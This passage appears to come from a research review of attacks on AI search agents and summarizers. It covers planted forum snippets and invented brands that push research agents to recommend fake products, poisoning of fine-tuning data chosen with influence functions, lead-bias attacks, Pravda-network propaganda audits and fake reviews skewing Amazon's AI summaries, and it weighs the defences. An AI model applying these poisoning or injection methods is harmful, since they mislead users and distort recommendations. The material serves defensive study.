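| Scepticism prompt | Give less weight to unfamiliar brands that several independent sources do not support | Fooled rate rose from 43% to 53% | Not measured |
| Prior filter | Keep only brands that the model also names without any pages | Removed from 95% of answers | Lost 68% of real recommendations |
| Agreement filter | Keep only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removed from 90% of answers | Lost 63% of real recommendations |
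| Credibility re-ranking | Put editorial pages first and user-generated pages last | Fooled rate fell from 50% to 42% | No recommendations deleted |

The scepticism prompt raised the fooled rate for the commercial models, from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 21% to 51% for GPT-5.4. It lowered the rate for the open models by an average of three percentage points. Luo and Chen suggest that the prompt's warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have ignored.

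A simpler explanation is that the models followed the prompt's instruction to look for support from several independent sources. The invented brand was on the first three pages, while about half of the real brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three. Part of the increase may also come from the scoring, because the benchmark counts a model as fooled whenever the invented name appears in its answer. A model told to exclude doubtful brands might list the ones it excluded. Luo and Chen checked that the mentions were endorsements in the main evaluation, but that evaluation did not use this prompt.

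Both filters removed the invented brand, but they also discarded most of the useful answer. The prior filter also defeats the purpose of a web search, because it blocks any restaurant or product the model does not already know. The agreement filter works only if the operator guesses how many pages the attacker controls. When it required three pages instead of four, it caught the invented brand in 2% of cases and still removed 49% of the real recommendations. An attacker with a fourth page would presumably get past the four-page requirement too. Methods such as Jiang and colleagues' peer-prediction scoring measure how informative the agreement between sources is, which a page count cannot do.

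Re-ranking modestly lowered the fooled rate for all six open models tested. It removed the invented brand from 219 answers and introduced it into 106 others. The test probably underestimates this defence, because Luo and Chen altered the top three results regardless of page type and classified only about a third of them as user-generated. Some of the others were editorial or commercial pages, which re-ranking could move up. If an attacker could write only on forums, re-ranking would move all their pages down. However, re-ranking depends on knowing what kind of site each page comes from, and the rules covered only 63% of the sites in the results.

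A trained ranker may do better than a fixed rule. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, start from pairs of pages, one original and one that an attacker has rewritten to attract citations. Their ranker learns to place both the original and another honest page above the rewritten version. A penalty discourages it from changing the relative order of the two honest pages. In a second stage, another model uses earlier successes and failures to write advice on judging sources, and the model that writes the answer receives this advice.

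This defence cut the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% across seven rewriting methods and five models, while answers still used honest evidence 94% as much as before. But the rewritten pages state the same facts as the originals and change only the presentation, for example by adding statistics and citations. A short comment praising an invented brand may lack these features, so the result may not carry over to FORGE or WARP.

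### One sentence on a forum page

FORGE assumes that the altered pages rank highly, while WARP uses pages that already do. Zhang and colleagues grouped their 176 questions into 11 topics, such as dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a Comcast Xfinity contract. For each agent and topic, the team chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often and wrote a sentence of about 13 words recommending an invented product, business or service.

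The researchers' software intercepted each agent's searches and added the sentence to the end of the search engine's snippet whenever the chosen page appeared. Nobody posted the sentence on the web. This setup favours the attacker in two ways. A real search engine selects which words of a long thread to show and might never select the planted ones. The team also chose the target pages from records of the agents' own searches on these questions, whereas an outsider would have to guess them by running similar searches.

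| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mention, exposed runs only | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole forum section | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole forum section | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
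| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole forum section | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

According to the paper's results table, the report named the invented entity in 38% to 51% of runs that retrieved the planted text. Across all runs, altering one page led to a mention in 22% to 37% of reports. The abstract describes the 38% to 51% figure as the share of generated reports that cite the planted text, but *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, in Tom's Guide, correctly describes it as a rate among runs that retrieved the source.

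Altering more pages mostly helped the attacker by raising exposure. With OmniThink, however, altering a whole forum section raised exposure to 86.4% but produced slightly fewer mentions than altering one page. Zhang and colleagues attribute this resistance to OmniThink keeping only the best-matching pieces of text.

The topic mattered as much as the agent. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed runs, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more cautious about unknown currencies. For the two supplement topics, muscle building and weight loss, exposure was almost zero because few forum pages came up repeatedly in the searches.

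Longer planted texts worked better against two of the agents. On the Comcast topic, Co-STORM mentioned the invented service in 15% of exposed runs when the planted text had about eight words, 72% with 13 words and 100% with 21. STORM's rate rose from 43% to 89% over the same range, while OmniThink's showed no clear pattern. Rates for single topics are unstable, though. In the main test, Co-STORM's rate on this topic was 41%, compared with 72% here, even though both planted texts had about 13 words.

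### Full threads and questions about supplements

Zhang and colleagues tested how far a full discussion dilutes planted text by giving the agents complete Reddit threads, with a median length of about 1,000 words, and putting the planted text at the end. They altered three pages per topic and used about 130 words of planted text instead of 13. Among exposed runs, the invented name appeared in 52.5% of reports by Co-STORM, 40.6% by STORM and 29.7% by OmniThink. Across all runs, the figures were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%.

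With full threads, the rate among exposed runs was about the same as in the one-page snippet test for Co-STORM and modestly lower for the other two agents. The three-page snippet test is the fairer comparison, and its rate was 9 to 12 percentage points higher than with full threads. The planted text was also ten times as long in the full threads, which may have offset some of the dilution. The full-thread test is still the stronger evidence for a practical attack, because it does not depend on the search engine choosing the planted words for its snippet. The team also left the text in an unfavourable position, whereas a real attacker could try to get a comment near the top of the thread.

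Zhang and colleagues ran another experiment after forum moderators reported real attempts to influence AI answers about medical supplements. They turned posts from medical supplement forums into 460 questions about compounds with little good evidence behind them, then gave the questions to Co-STORM. The planted snippet promoted a compound that does not exist. The snippet reached the agent in 99 runs, and the compound's name appeared in 46 reports, or 46.5% of those 99 runs and 10.0% of all runs.

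Exposure was much lower than in most of the original topics, probably because the questions were more varied and a single page was relevant to fewer of them. A mention is also weaker than a recommendation. But in one report the team reproduces, the agent wrote that some users had switched to the invented compound and found it better, which could persuade a reader to look for it. A seller could then supply anything under that name.

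### Blocking forums and filtering text

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of their defences stops the attack without making the reports worse. Their measurements hardly support this for the simplest defence, which blocks eight sites with user-generated content. With these sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 web pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports were about 6% shorter. A language model that graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

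The researchers reply that these measures are too crude to detect the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since a restaurant guide could still score well on coverage and relevance after it stops reflecting what local people think. But that leaves the harm unproven. A better test would be to ask people who know the subject which recommendations they would rather follow. The team tried blocking only on Co-STORM. OmniThink might lose more, because it retrieves fewer pages and relies more on these sites.

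Commercial research agents already differ in how often they cite user-generated sites. Over the same 176 questions, OpenAI Deep Research cited such sites in 3 of 748 citations (0.4%), and Gemini Deep Research did so in 623 of 5,157 (12.1%). OpenAI's product might still use these pages without citing them, since citations do not show everything an agent has read. A block on eight large sites also does not cover smaller forums.

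Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, work against attacks that assemble strings of odd words by automatic optimization. They failed in WARP because a language model wrote the planted sentences, which had lower perplexity than ordinary forum posts. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore mostly remove honest comments. Removing low-perplexity text instead would not help much. With three related measures, the chance of correctly identifying the planted snippet in a random pair of one planted and one honest snippet was between 62% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

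A language model could also screen each source for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many model calls this would add, but not how well it would work. Screening only user-generated pages would increase the number of calls by 7% to 11%, and screening all pages would increase it by 33% to 61%.

The last defence compared finished reports, since a report distorted by planted text might differ noticeably from one written without the attack. The team converted the reports into vectors to measure their similarity. For Co-STORM, successfully attacked reports had a similarity of 0.857 to the clean report on the same question. Clean reports on different questions within a topic had an average similarity of 0.723, so the attacked reports did not stand out. Results for the other two agents were similar.

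This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. The conclusion is probably still right for this kind of filter, since one added recommendation barely changes the overall meaning of a report of several hundred words. A check on individual claims might still work, such as flagging a business that only one forum comment mentions.

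### Newer models and live services

All three agents in WARP ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, so a newer one might produce different rates. FORGE's inserted paragraph had no effect on GPT-5.4 but worked in most cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the outcome would depend heavily on the model.

A later experiment found that a newer OpenAI model was still vulnerable, even to a claim that contains no praise. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, took 1,000 informational articles and rewrote one sentence in each to include an invented brand. The sentence could not recommend the brand or call it better than others. Five models then answered questions that did not name the brand, and GPT-5-mini repeated it most often. When the question was closely related to the article and the brand came from the article's own field,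 GPT-5-mini named the brand in 62.7% of all answers and in 75.9% of those for which the system had retrieved the altered passage. Another model classified 45.3% of all answers as presenting the brand as something the user could choose.

With broader questions, the share of all answers that named the brand fell to 35.3%, mostly because the system retrieved the passage less often. When it did retrieve the passage, 66.8% of answers still named the brand. The system probably retrieved the passage more often than it would on the web, because the search covered only the 1,000 articles and the closely related questions came from the articles themselves. That caveat applies less to the high rates after retrieval, which suggest that a sentence can become a recommendation without sounding like advertising. However, the attacker must be able to publish or edit an article, not just comment on one.

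Neither WARP nor FORGE attacked a live service, which would have meant publishing false recommendations where real users could find them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* describes a live test with harmless invented topics. The researchers published 27 articles about an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion, and questioned ten AI-search services for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail from them.

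The product was harder to promote than the concept. Once a service had cited an article about the concept, 32.2% of its answers from that day on repeated a planted detail. For the product, only 4 of 85 (4.7%) did, even though 36.4% of the answers cited an article about it. In the researchers' later test with ten other invented topics, the share of all answers that repeated a detail was much higher, at 28.8%. The repetition rates count only specific names, phrases and figures, so they would exclude an answer that praised the product only in general terms.

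The choice of website strongly affected exposure. The team wrote five pairs of matching articles and published one of each pair on a site that AI-search services often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. On the other sites, it took at least 20 posts to get a citation, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received none within a week.

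## News summaries: attack experiments and audits of chatbots

News writers usually put the most important facts in the opening sentences, so a model trained to summarize news articles learns to rely on those sentences. Researchers call this lead bias. An attacker can use it to identify where a small change will have a large effect, as Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) demonstrated in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*. They imagine an attacker who places false stories in several outlets and wants to keep them out of the summaries that fact-checkers read, so that nobody debunks them.

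### Small changes to the opening sentences

Thota and Nilizadeh gave each model a set of related documents, either news articles or scientific papers, and altered the first two or three sentences of the first document. They chose important words that also appeared in the normal summary, then misspelled them, replaced them with synonyms or swapped letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. They also moved whole sentences and documents. The table shows how often the summaries of news articles still included the lead.

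| Change | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Characters deleted | 17.4% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| Synonyms | 36.2% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Whole words in look-alike letters | 16.3% | 36.6% | 64.7% | 32.9% |
| Sentence moved from top to bottom | 20.2% | 28.7% | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| First document moved to the end | 10.9% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 11.9% |

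A few missing characters made BART drop the lead, but the chatbots kept it despite the same errors. Look-alike letters worked on all four models. The last two rows show lead bias more than an attack, because a sentence at the bottom of a page is no longer a lead, and an attacker rarely controls the order in which a system reads its documents. The figures also depend on how strictly the scoring matches text, since a summary that paraphrased the lead or corrected its spelling might be counted as dropping it.

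BART, T5 and Pegasus, the main models in this study, date from around 2020 and are outdated. Developers trained them specifically for tasks like summarization, whereas today's summarizers are mostly general chatbots. Newer versions have also replaced the three chatbots in the table. Evidence on whether position matters in current models is mixed: it hardly mattered in Zhu and colleagues' peer-review experiment but mattered a great deal in FORGE. Neither experiment tested whether damaged words can make a current model leave out the main point of a news story.

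### Poisoned training data

Developers often adapt a general model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples. An attacker could publish a fine-tuning dataset in which some of the summaries are false. Thota and Nilizadeh built such datasets from 2,000 documents with summaries, leaving the documents unchanged and altering between 50 and 1,000 of the summaries (2.5% to 50%).

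To choose which summaries to alter, they used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a test document t would change if one training example z counted for more:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient (how the error changes as each parameter changes), and H describes how the gradient of the total training error changes. The team altered examples with a large influence because those affect the model most.

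In one version of the attack, the false summaries reversed the tone of the originals. Poisoning 5% of the data changed the models' behaviour slightly, and poisoning 30% changed all three models' behaviour substantially. In another version, the false summaries contained toxic language, and the effect became noticeable at about 15%. Poisoning also made the models copy sentences from the source instead of paraphrasing, starting at 7.5% for BART and 10% for T5 and Pegasus.

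The attacker does not need to know which model the victim will train. When the team chose the examples using BART and then trained T5 on them, T5 reversed the tone of 23% of news summaries when 10% of the data was poisoned and 80% when 20% was poisoned. For scientific papers, the figures were 9% and 58%. But poisoning 20% of this dataset takes 400 false summaries, so the attacker would probably have to publish the dataset or contribute a large part of it.

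### Detecting and reversing the damage

Two years later, the same researchers proposed a defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) and tested it on nine models, including small open ones such as Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 and Mistral 7B. They added two subtler attacks, one that changes a single fact in each summary and one that skews how summaries portray a demographic group.

The defence ranks the training examples by influence and treats the top 20% as suspects. Automatic checks then flag suspects whose summary is toxic, skews a group's portrayal, or contradicts the document's tone or facts. To make the model unlearn the flagged examples, the defence reverses ordinary training, adjusting the model's parameters in small steps to increase its error on those examples. It stops if summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse.

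With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell by only 0.004. The models also largely went back to paraphrasing. Their copying scores, where higher means more copying, were 0.59 to 0.71 before the attack, 0.77 to 0.90 after it and 0.62 to 0.74 after unlearning.

The checks probably find a smaller share of the poisoned examples than the paper's figures suggest. Thota and Nilizadeh report that 86% to 96% of the examples the checks flagged were poisoned, and that the checks found 84% to 94% of the poisoned examples. But only 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples were among the suspects, so the 84% to 94% can only refer to those. Multiplying these two ranges shows that the checks found about 60% to 80% of all poisoned examples. Spreading the poison evenly across high-, medium-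 and low-influence examples reduced the reported detection rate from 90% to 74%.

Unlearning took 14 minutes, but computing the influence scores took another 14, which reduces the time it saves. Removing the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch took 18 minutes and restored normal behaviour completely. Unlearning has a clearer advantage for larger models, where each retraining takes several hours. The influence scores take about three hours to compute, but only once, and each round of unlearning takes eight minutes.

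A developer who downloads a finished model cannot inspect its training data. For this case, Thota and Nilizadeh alter the lead sentences of test documents, as in their 2024 attack, and compute

S = (E₁ − E₀) / E₀

where E₀ is the share of unaltered leads that the model drops and E₁ is the share of altered leads that it drops. Clean models averaged 3.0 and poisoned models 8.2 or more. A threshold of 7.5 separated them without error.

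The average of 3.0 means that even clean models dropped altered leads about four times as often as unaltered ones. Lead attacks therefore seem to work on some newer open models, although the average also includes BART, T5 and Pegasus. The scores for poisoned models are harder to explain. A model cannot drop more than 100% of altered leads, so it can score above 7.5 only if it drops less than 12% of unaltered ones. In the 2024 study, the three older models dropped 13% to 17% of unaltered leads in news and 27% to 31% in scientific papers. To score that high, poisoned models would have to include unaltered leads more often than those models did. The researchers argue that poisoning strengthens lead bias, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

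Neither part of the defence protects a clean model that reads a planted article. Unlearning also requires the model's parameters, which the makers of the leading commercial chatbots do not release.

### The Pravda network

Outside researchers audit commercial chatbots by asking them questions and scoring the answers. Many of these audits concern the Pravda network, a coordinated group of websites that look like separate outlets and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages since June 2023, with about 18,000 more each day in October 2026. In February 2024, the French agency Viginum linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea.

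Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network probably publishes for machines, in the hope that language models will repeat its claims, a practice the nonprofit called LLM grooming.

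That conclusion is inferred from high output and low readership, but there is also evidence that Russian propagandists have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organization under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the agency planned encyclopedia-like sites to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them. However, the agency is a different organization from TigerWeb, so the documents do not establish the purpose of the Pravda network.

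A Pravda article could reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. A developer could include it in the training data, and the model could repeat its claims from memory. Or the chatbot could find the article during a web search and summarize it, the kind of attack that FORGE and WARP simulate. NewsGuard's report mentions both routes, but press coverage sometimes mentioned only one. Meduza (2025), for example, ran a headline about flooded training data.

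### NewsGuard's audit and the replies

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways. In the "innocent" prompt, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true. In the "leading" prompt, it treated the claim as true. In the "malign" prompt, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither. In 56 answers (12.4%), the chatbot linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

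The headline figure combines all three kinds of prompt. Two thirds of the 450 answers were to prompts that assumed the claim was true or tried to elicit it, and NewsGuard does not report how often chatbots repeated the claim for each kind. Analysts also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. But chatbots also gave false answers to neutral questions. When NewsGuard simply asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots wrongly said they had. Six accepted the false premise when asked why Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network.

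A larger problem is that the audit has no baseline. The Pravda network copies its claims from state media and other sites, so a chatbot could have repeated many of them even if the network had never existed. The links are better evidence of the network's influence, but they appear in only an eighth of the answers, and some of those answers refuted the claim.

The most detailed reply is *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* published in October 2025. The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

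The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their prompts covered widely debunked claims, five came from NewsGuard and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. By their count, NewsGuard's prompts led to 14 citations and those matching obscure stories led to 20, which leaves none for the widely debunked claims. They argue that citations would have appeared for all kinds of prompt if the network had influenced the models broadly.

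This is good evidence about where the risk is, but it does not rule out manipulation. A propagandist who invents a story creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered, then supplies the only pages about it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, so the two explanations are compatible. Similarly, FORGE's invented brands were most successful where the models seemed to have the least knowledge.

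Data voids can also close. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, including the one about the effigy. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two prompts are weak evidence, but by then fact-checkers had published material that the chatbots could find.

### Audits from 2026

Newer models still repeat such claims when reliable coverage is missing. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those cases (about 34% of all answers) and Claude in 28% (about 20% of all answers).

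Asked whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, although the answer accurately describes the available sources and warns the reader about them. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, while Mistral did so in 20%. Over eight attempts at the village question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

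The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

| Audit | Answers | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | False claims on Pravda sites, with neutral, leading and malign prompts | 33.6% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
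| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | 5% confirmed the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 from five models | Claims by one sanctioned organization | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, 2026 | 256 from two models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a rebuttal |

The differences mostly reflect which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as repetition, so the table does not show a trend over time. It also does not show how often ordinary users get such answers, because every team chose questions about known propaganda.

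### Evidence for each route

The audits mainly concern live retrieval. In NewsGuard's test, published in early March 2025, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February, which was too recent to have been in the model's training data. GDI's question about the village concerned a July 2026 announcement, which the models found by searching.

Citations are an imperfect measure of exposure, however. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found that popular models rarely cite Pravda links. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways and gave citations for only one of them.

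Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve the retrieval problem. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but Claude may have found the same claims on other sites. NewsGuard had warned of this, since the Pravda network only republishes what others have written.

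NewsGuard has a commercial interest in another kind of filter. In its own test, two of its datasets eliminated false claims from a model's answers about a set of Russian influence operations. That result may not hold for claims the datasets do not yet cover.

Researchers have shown that Pravda articles are available to developers as training data, but not that training on them changes what models write. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. CheckFirst puts the number at about 40,000 English-language articles. Common Crawl contains billions of pages, and developers filter and deduplicate them before training. The summarization experiments poisoned 5% to 30% of small fine-tuning datasets, so their results can't be used to estimate the effect of these articles.

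A test without web access comes closer to measuring the effect of training. An Estonian institute turned off web search and asked models 75 questions about Russian disinformation in three languages, and gentic.news reports a clear gap between the best and worst models. The gap could come from differences in training data or in how companies train their models to handle contested claims. A model that repeated propaganda from memory might also have learned it directly from Russian state media rather than from the network. Measuring the network's contribution would require training two models that differ only in whether their data includes its articles.

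At least one developer has tried to keep propaganda out of its training data. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) blocked websites linked to propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted that text into 200 topics and removed the ones related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. A filter this broad presumably also removes accurate Russian writing on the same subjects.

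### Summaries of genuine and planted news together

None of these studies had a current model summarize a fixed set of genuine news articles with and without planted ones, which would be the most direct test. Thota and Nilizadeh used sets of news articles, but they altered a genuine article to remove its main point rather than adding a false article. The audits cover newer models, but the auditors did not choose the pages the chatbots read or record all of them. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) also find that researchers have studied models much less as targets of misinformation than as tools for producing or detecting it.

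*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) tested models on a mix of relevant and irrelevant news articles, though without an attacker. A search system chose the articles, and in one set-up only 22% of those it returned belonged to the story. The score of PRIMERA, a model built for summarizing several documents, fell from 31.7 to 24.3 on a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. GPT-3.5's score fell from 23.9 to 21.4.

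Irrelevant articles lowered the scores, while duplicates and changes in order made little difference. The result on order is compatible with Thota and Nilizadeh's finding that moving the first document to the end usually removed its lead from the summary, because a summary can lose one article's lead and still match the reference fairly well overall. The result on duplicates is limited evidence about a network that republishes one story on many sites, because one added sentence would hardly change the score, as with WARP's comparison of whole reports. A test with planted news would have to check for the planted claim itself.

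## Observational evidence from review summaries on shopping sites

Shopping sites summarize genuine and planted reviews together every day. Amazon, Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp and the app stores of Apple and Google show AI summaries of customers' reviews. Sellers were buying fake reviews long before these summaries existed, mainly to raise their star ratings, and such reviews now also put planted claims from coordinated sources into the summarizer's input. Brett Hollenbeck, who studies fake reviews at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions* (2023) that sellers would immediately try to manipulate Amazon's summaries, which launched in August 2023.

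Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, looked for signs that this has happened. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from a revision about two months later, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (2026). They compared products that probably have many fake reviews with products that probably have few, because they could not remove the fake reviews and see how the summary changed. An attack success rate therefore can't be calculated, either over all runs or over exposed ones, but real shoppers read the summaries they studied.

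### How common themes gain weight

Zhai and Ching inferred Amazon's method from a description by its engineers and from what the site displays. Conventional machine-learning software extracts the themes that reviewers mention most often, such as "easy to use". It then classifies the tone of the reviews that mention each theme as positive or negative, and marks the theme as positive, mixed or negative overall. A small language model writes a paragraph from the themes and their marks. A review therefore counts once for each of these themes it mentions, and has no influence if it mentions none.

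This favours fake reviews because they are more likely to repeat the same points. Someone paid to praise a kettle they hardly know will probably say that it is well made and easy to use, while genuine customers write about their own kitchens and may each mention something different. Fake reviews also tend to be longer, so they can cover more themes.

Suppose a product has 80 genuine reviews that average 3 stars, and the seller buys 20 fake 5-star reviews. The average rises only to 3.4. But if 8 of the genuine reviews mention ease of use, 4 of them favourably, and all 20 fakes praise it, the fakes supply 20 of the 28 mentions, or 71%. The favourable share of mentions rises from 50% to 86%, which turns a mixed verdict on ease of use into a clearly good one.

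More generally, the share of mentions that come from fake reviews is

s = f·w₁ / (f·w₁ + (1 − f)·w₀)

where f is the share of reviews that are fake, and w₁ and w₀ are the average numbers of extracted themes that a fake and a genuine review mention. Zhai and Ching call fake reviews overrepresented when w₁ is greater than w₀. In the example, which has a single theme, w₁ is 1 and w₀ is 0.1.

The same mechanism can exaggerate complaints. Bloomberg's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) describes a home-and-garden product with 1,400 ratings of four or five stars. Its summary said that some customers found the quality poor, although critical feedback made up less than 2% of the ratings. This is a single case, and sellers have an interest in reporting such problems, but it is consistent with how the summaries are made. If satisfied customers each praise something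 different and the few dissatisfied ones all mention quality, then quality becomes a theme and is marked negative. A competitor could exploit this, though Zhai and Ching cite earlier research that found very few fake negative reviews on Amazon, probably because they are expensive and each seller has many rivals.

### How much more fake reviews count

To estimate w₁ and w₀, Zhai and Ching used reviews that other researchers had classified. They treated a five-star review as fake if its product came from a seller identified as a buyer of fake reviews and its author was a suspected fake reviewer. They then took the themes that Amazon displays for each product and counted how many each review mentioned, by matching words and meanings.

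The fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 themes, compared with 0.21 for the genuine ones. The fakes were also longer (58 words versus 46), more similar to one another, and slightly more positive in tone than genuine five-star reviews. Two other theme-extraction programs gave different counts, but both found more themes in the fake reviews.

A ratio of 1.9 is far below the 10 in the example. With the measured values, 20 fakes among 100 reviews would supply 32% of the mentions, rather than the 71% in the example. If the genuine mentions were evenly split, a theme would be 66% positive, compared with 60% if every review counted equally. On average, the method adds modestly to the harm the fakes would do anyway. A single theme that nearly all the fakes repeat could still be distorted as badly as in the example.

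Length may account for much of the difference. The fakes were 33% longer than genuine five-star reviews and mentioned 55% more themes. In the January version, Zhai and Ching used another measure, the share of reviews that fall into a cluster of similar texts. This was 50% for fakes and 44% for genuine five-star reviews. With a second way of converting text into vectors, the figures were 67% and 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that fakes outweigh genuine reviews in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that they outweigh genuine five-star reviews.

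Zhai and Ching argue that making the algorithms more accurate would worsen the bias. The themes that summaries report as common do appear often in the reviews, so a summary can mislead readers even when it is accurate.

### Comparing products on Amazon

For the wider comparison, Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,851 products on 29 September 2025 from the first seven pages of results for 159 popular search terms. About 14,500 of them had an AI summary. Because nobody can tell for certain which reviews are fake, they use three proxies. The first is the set of already classified reviews described above. The second is whether Amazon itself sells the product, because earlier research found that Amazon hardly ever buys fake reviews. Amazon sells 30% of the products in the sample. The third is a grade from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of a product's reviews from A to F.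 Zhai and Ching treat the 11% of products graded C or lower as suspect.

| Measure | Amazon-sold products compared with others | Suspect products compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Theme mentions per review | 0.33 compared with 0.45 | 0.75 compared with 0.40 |
| Marks on the themes, from −1 to 1 | 0.045 lower | 0.047 higher |
| Tone of the paragraph, from 1 to 5 | 0.08 lower | 0.11 higher |
| Sales rank after the launch of summaries | About 10% worse | About 20% better |

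Reviews of suspect products mention almost twice as many themes as reviews of other products. Zhai and Ching show that this implies overrepresentation if genuine reviews mention equally many themes for every product. That assumption is doubtful, because the gap is too large for fake reviews alone to explain. If a fake review mentions 1.9 times as many themes as a genuine one, about 98% of the suspect products' reviews would have to be fake, even if the other products had none. Controlling for category and search page reduces the gap by about a third, but more than half of the reviews would still have to be fake. Such shares are hard to believe, because most of the suspect products have a C grade, which RateBud describes as "good".

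Something else about these products must also matter. They may have fewer reviews, for instance, so that eight themes (the most that Amazon displayed for any product) cover more of what reviewers wrote. When Zhai and Ching looked only at products with fewer than eight themes, the gap narrowed from 0.35 to 0.24 mentions per review. Another problem is that RateBud's grade depends partly on the text of the reviews and the pattern of ratings. If RateBud marks a product down for repetitive reviews, its suspect products will share more themes because of how it grades them, whether or not anyone paid for the reviews.

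### Tone and price

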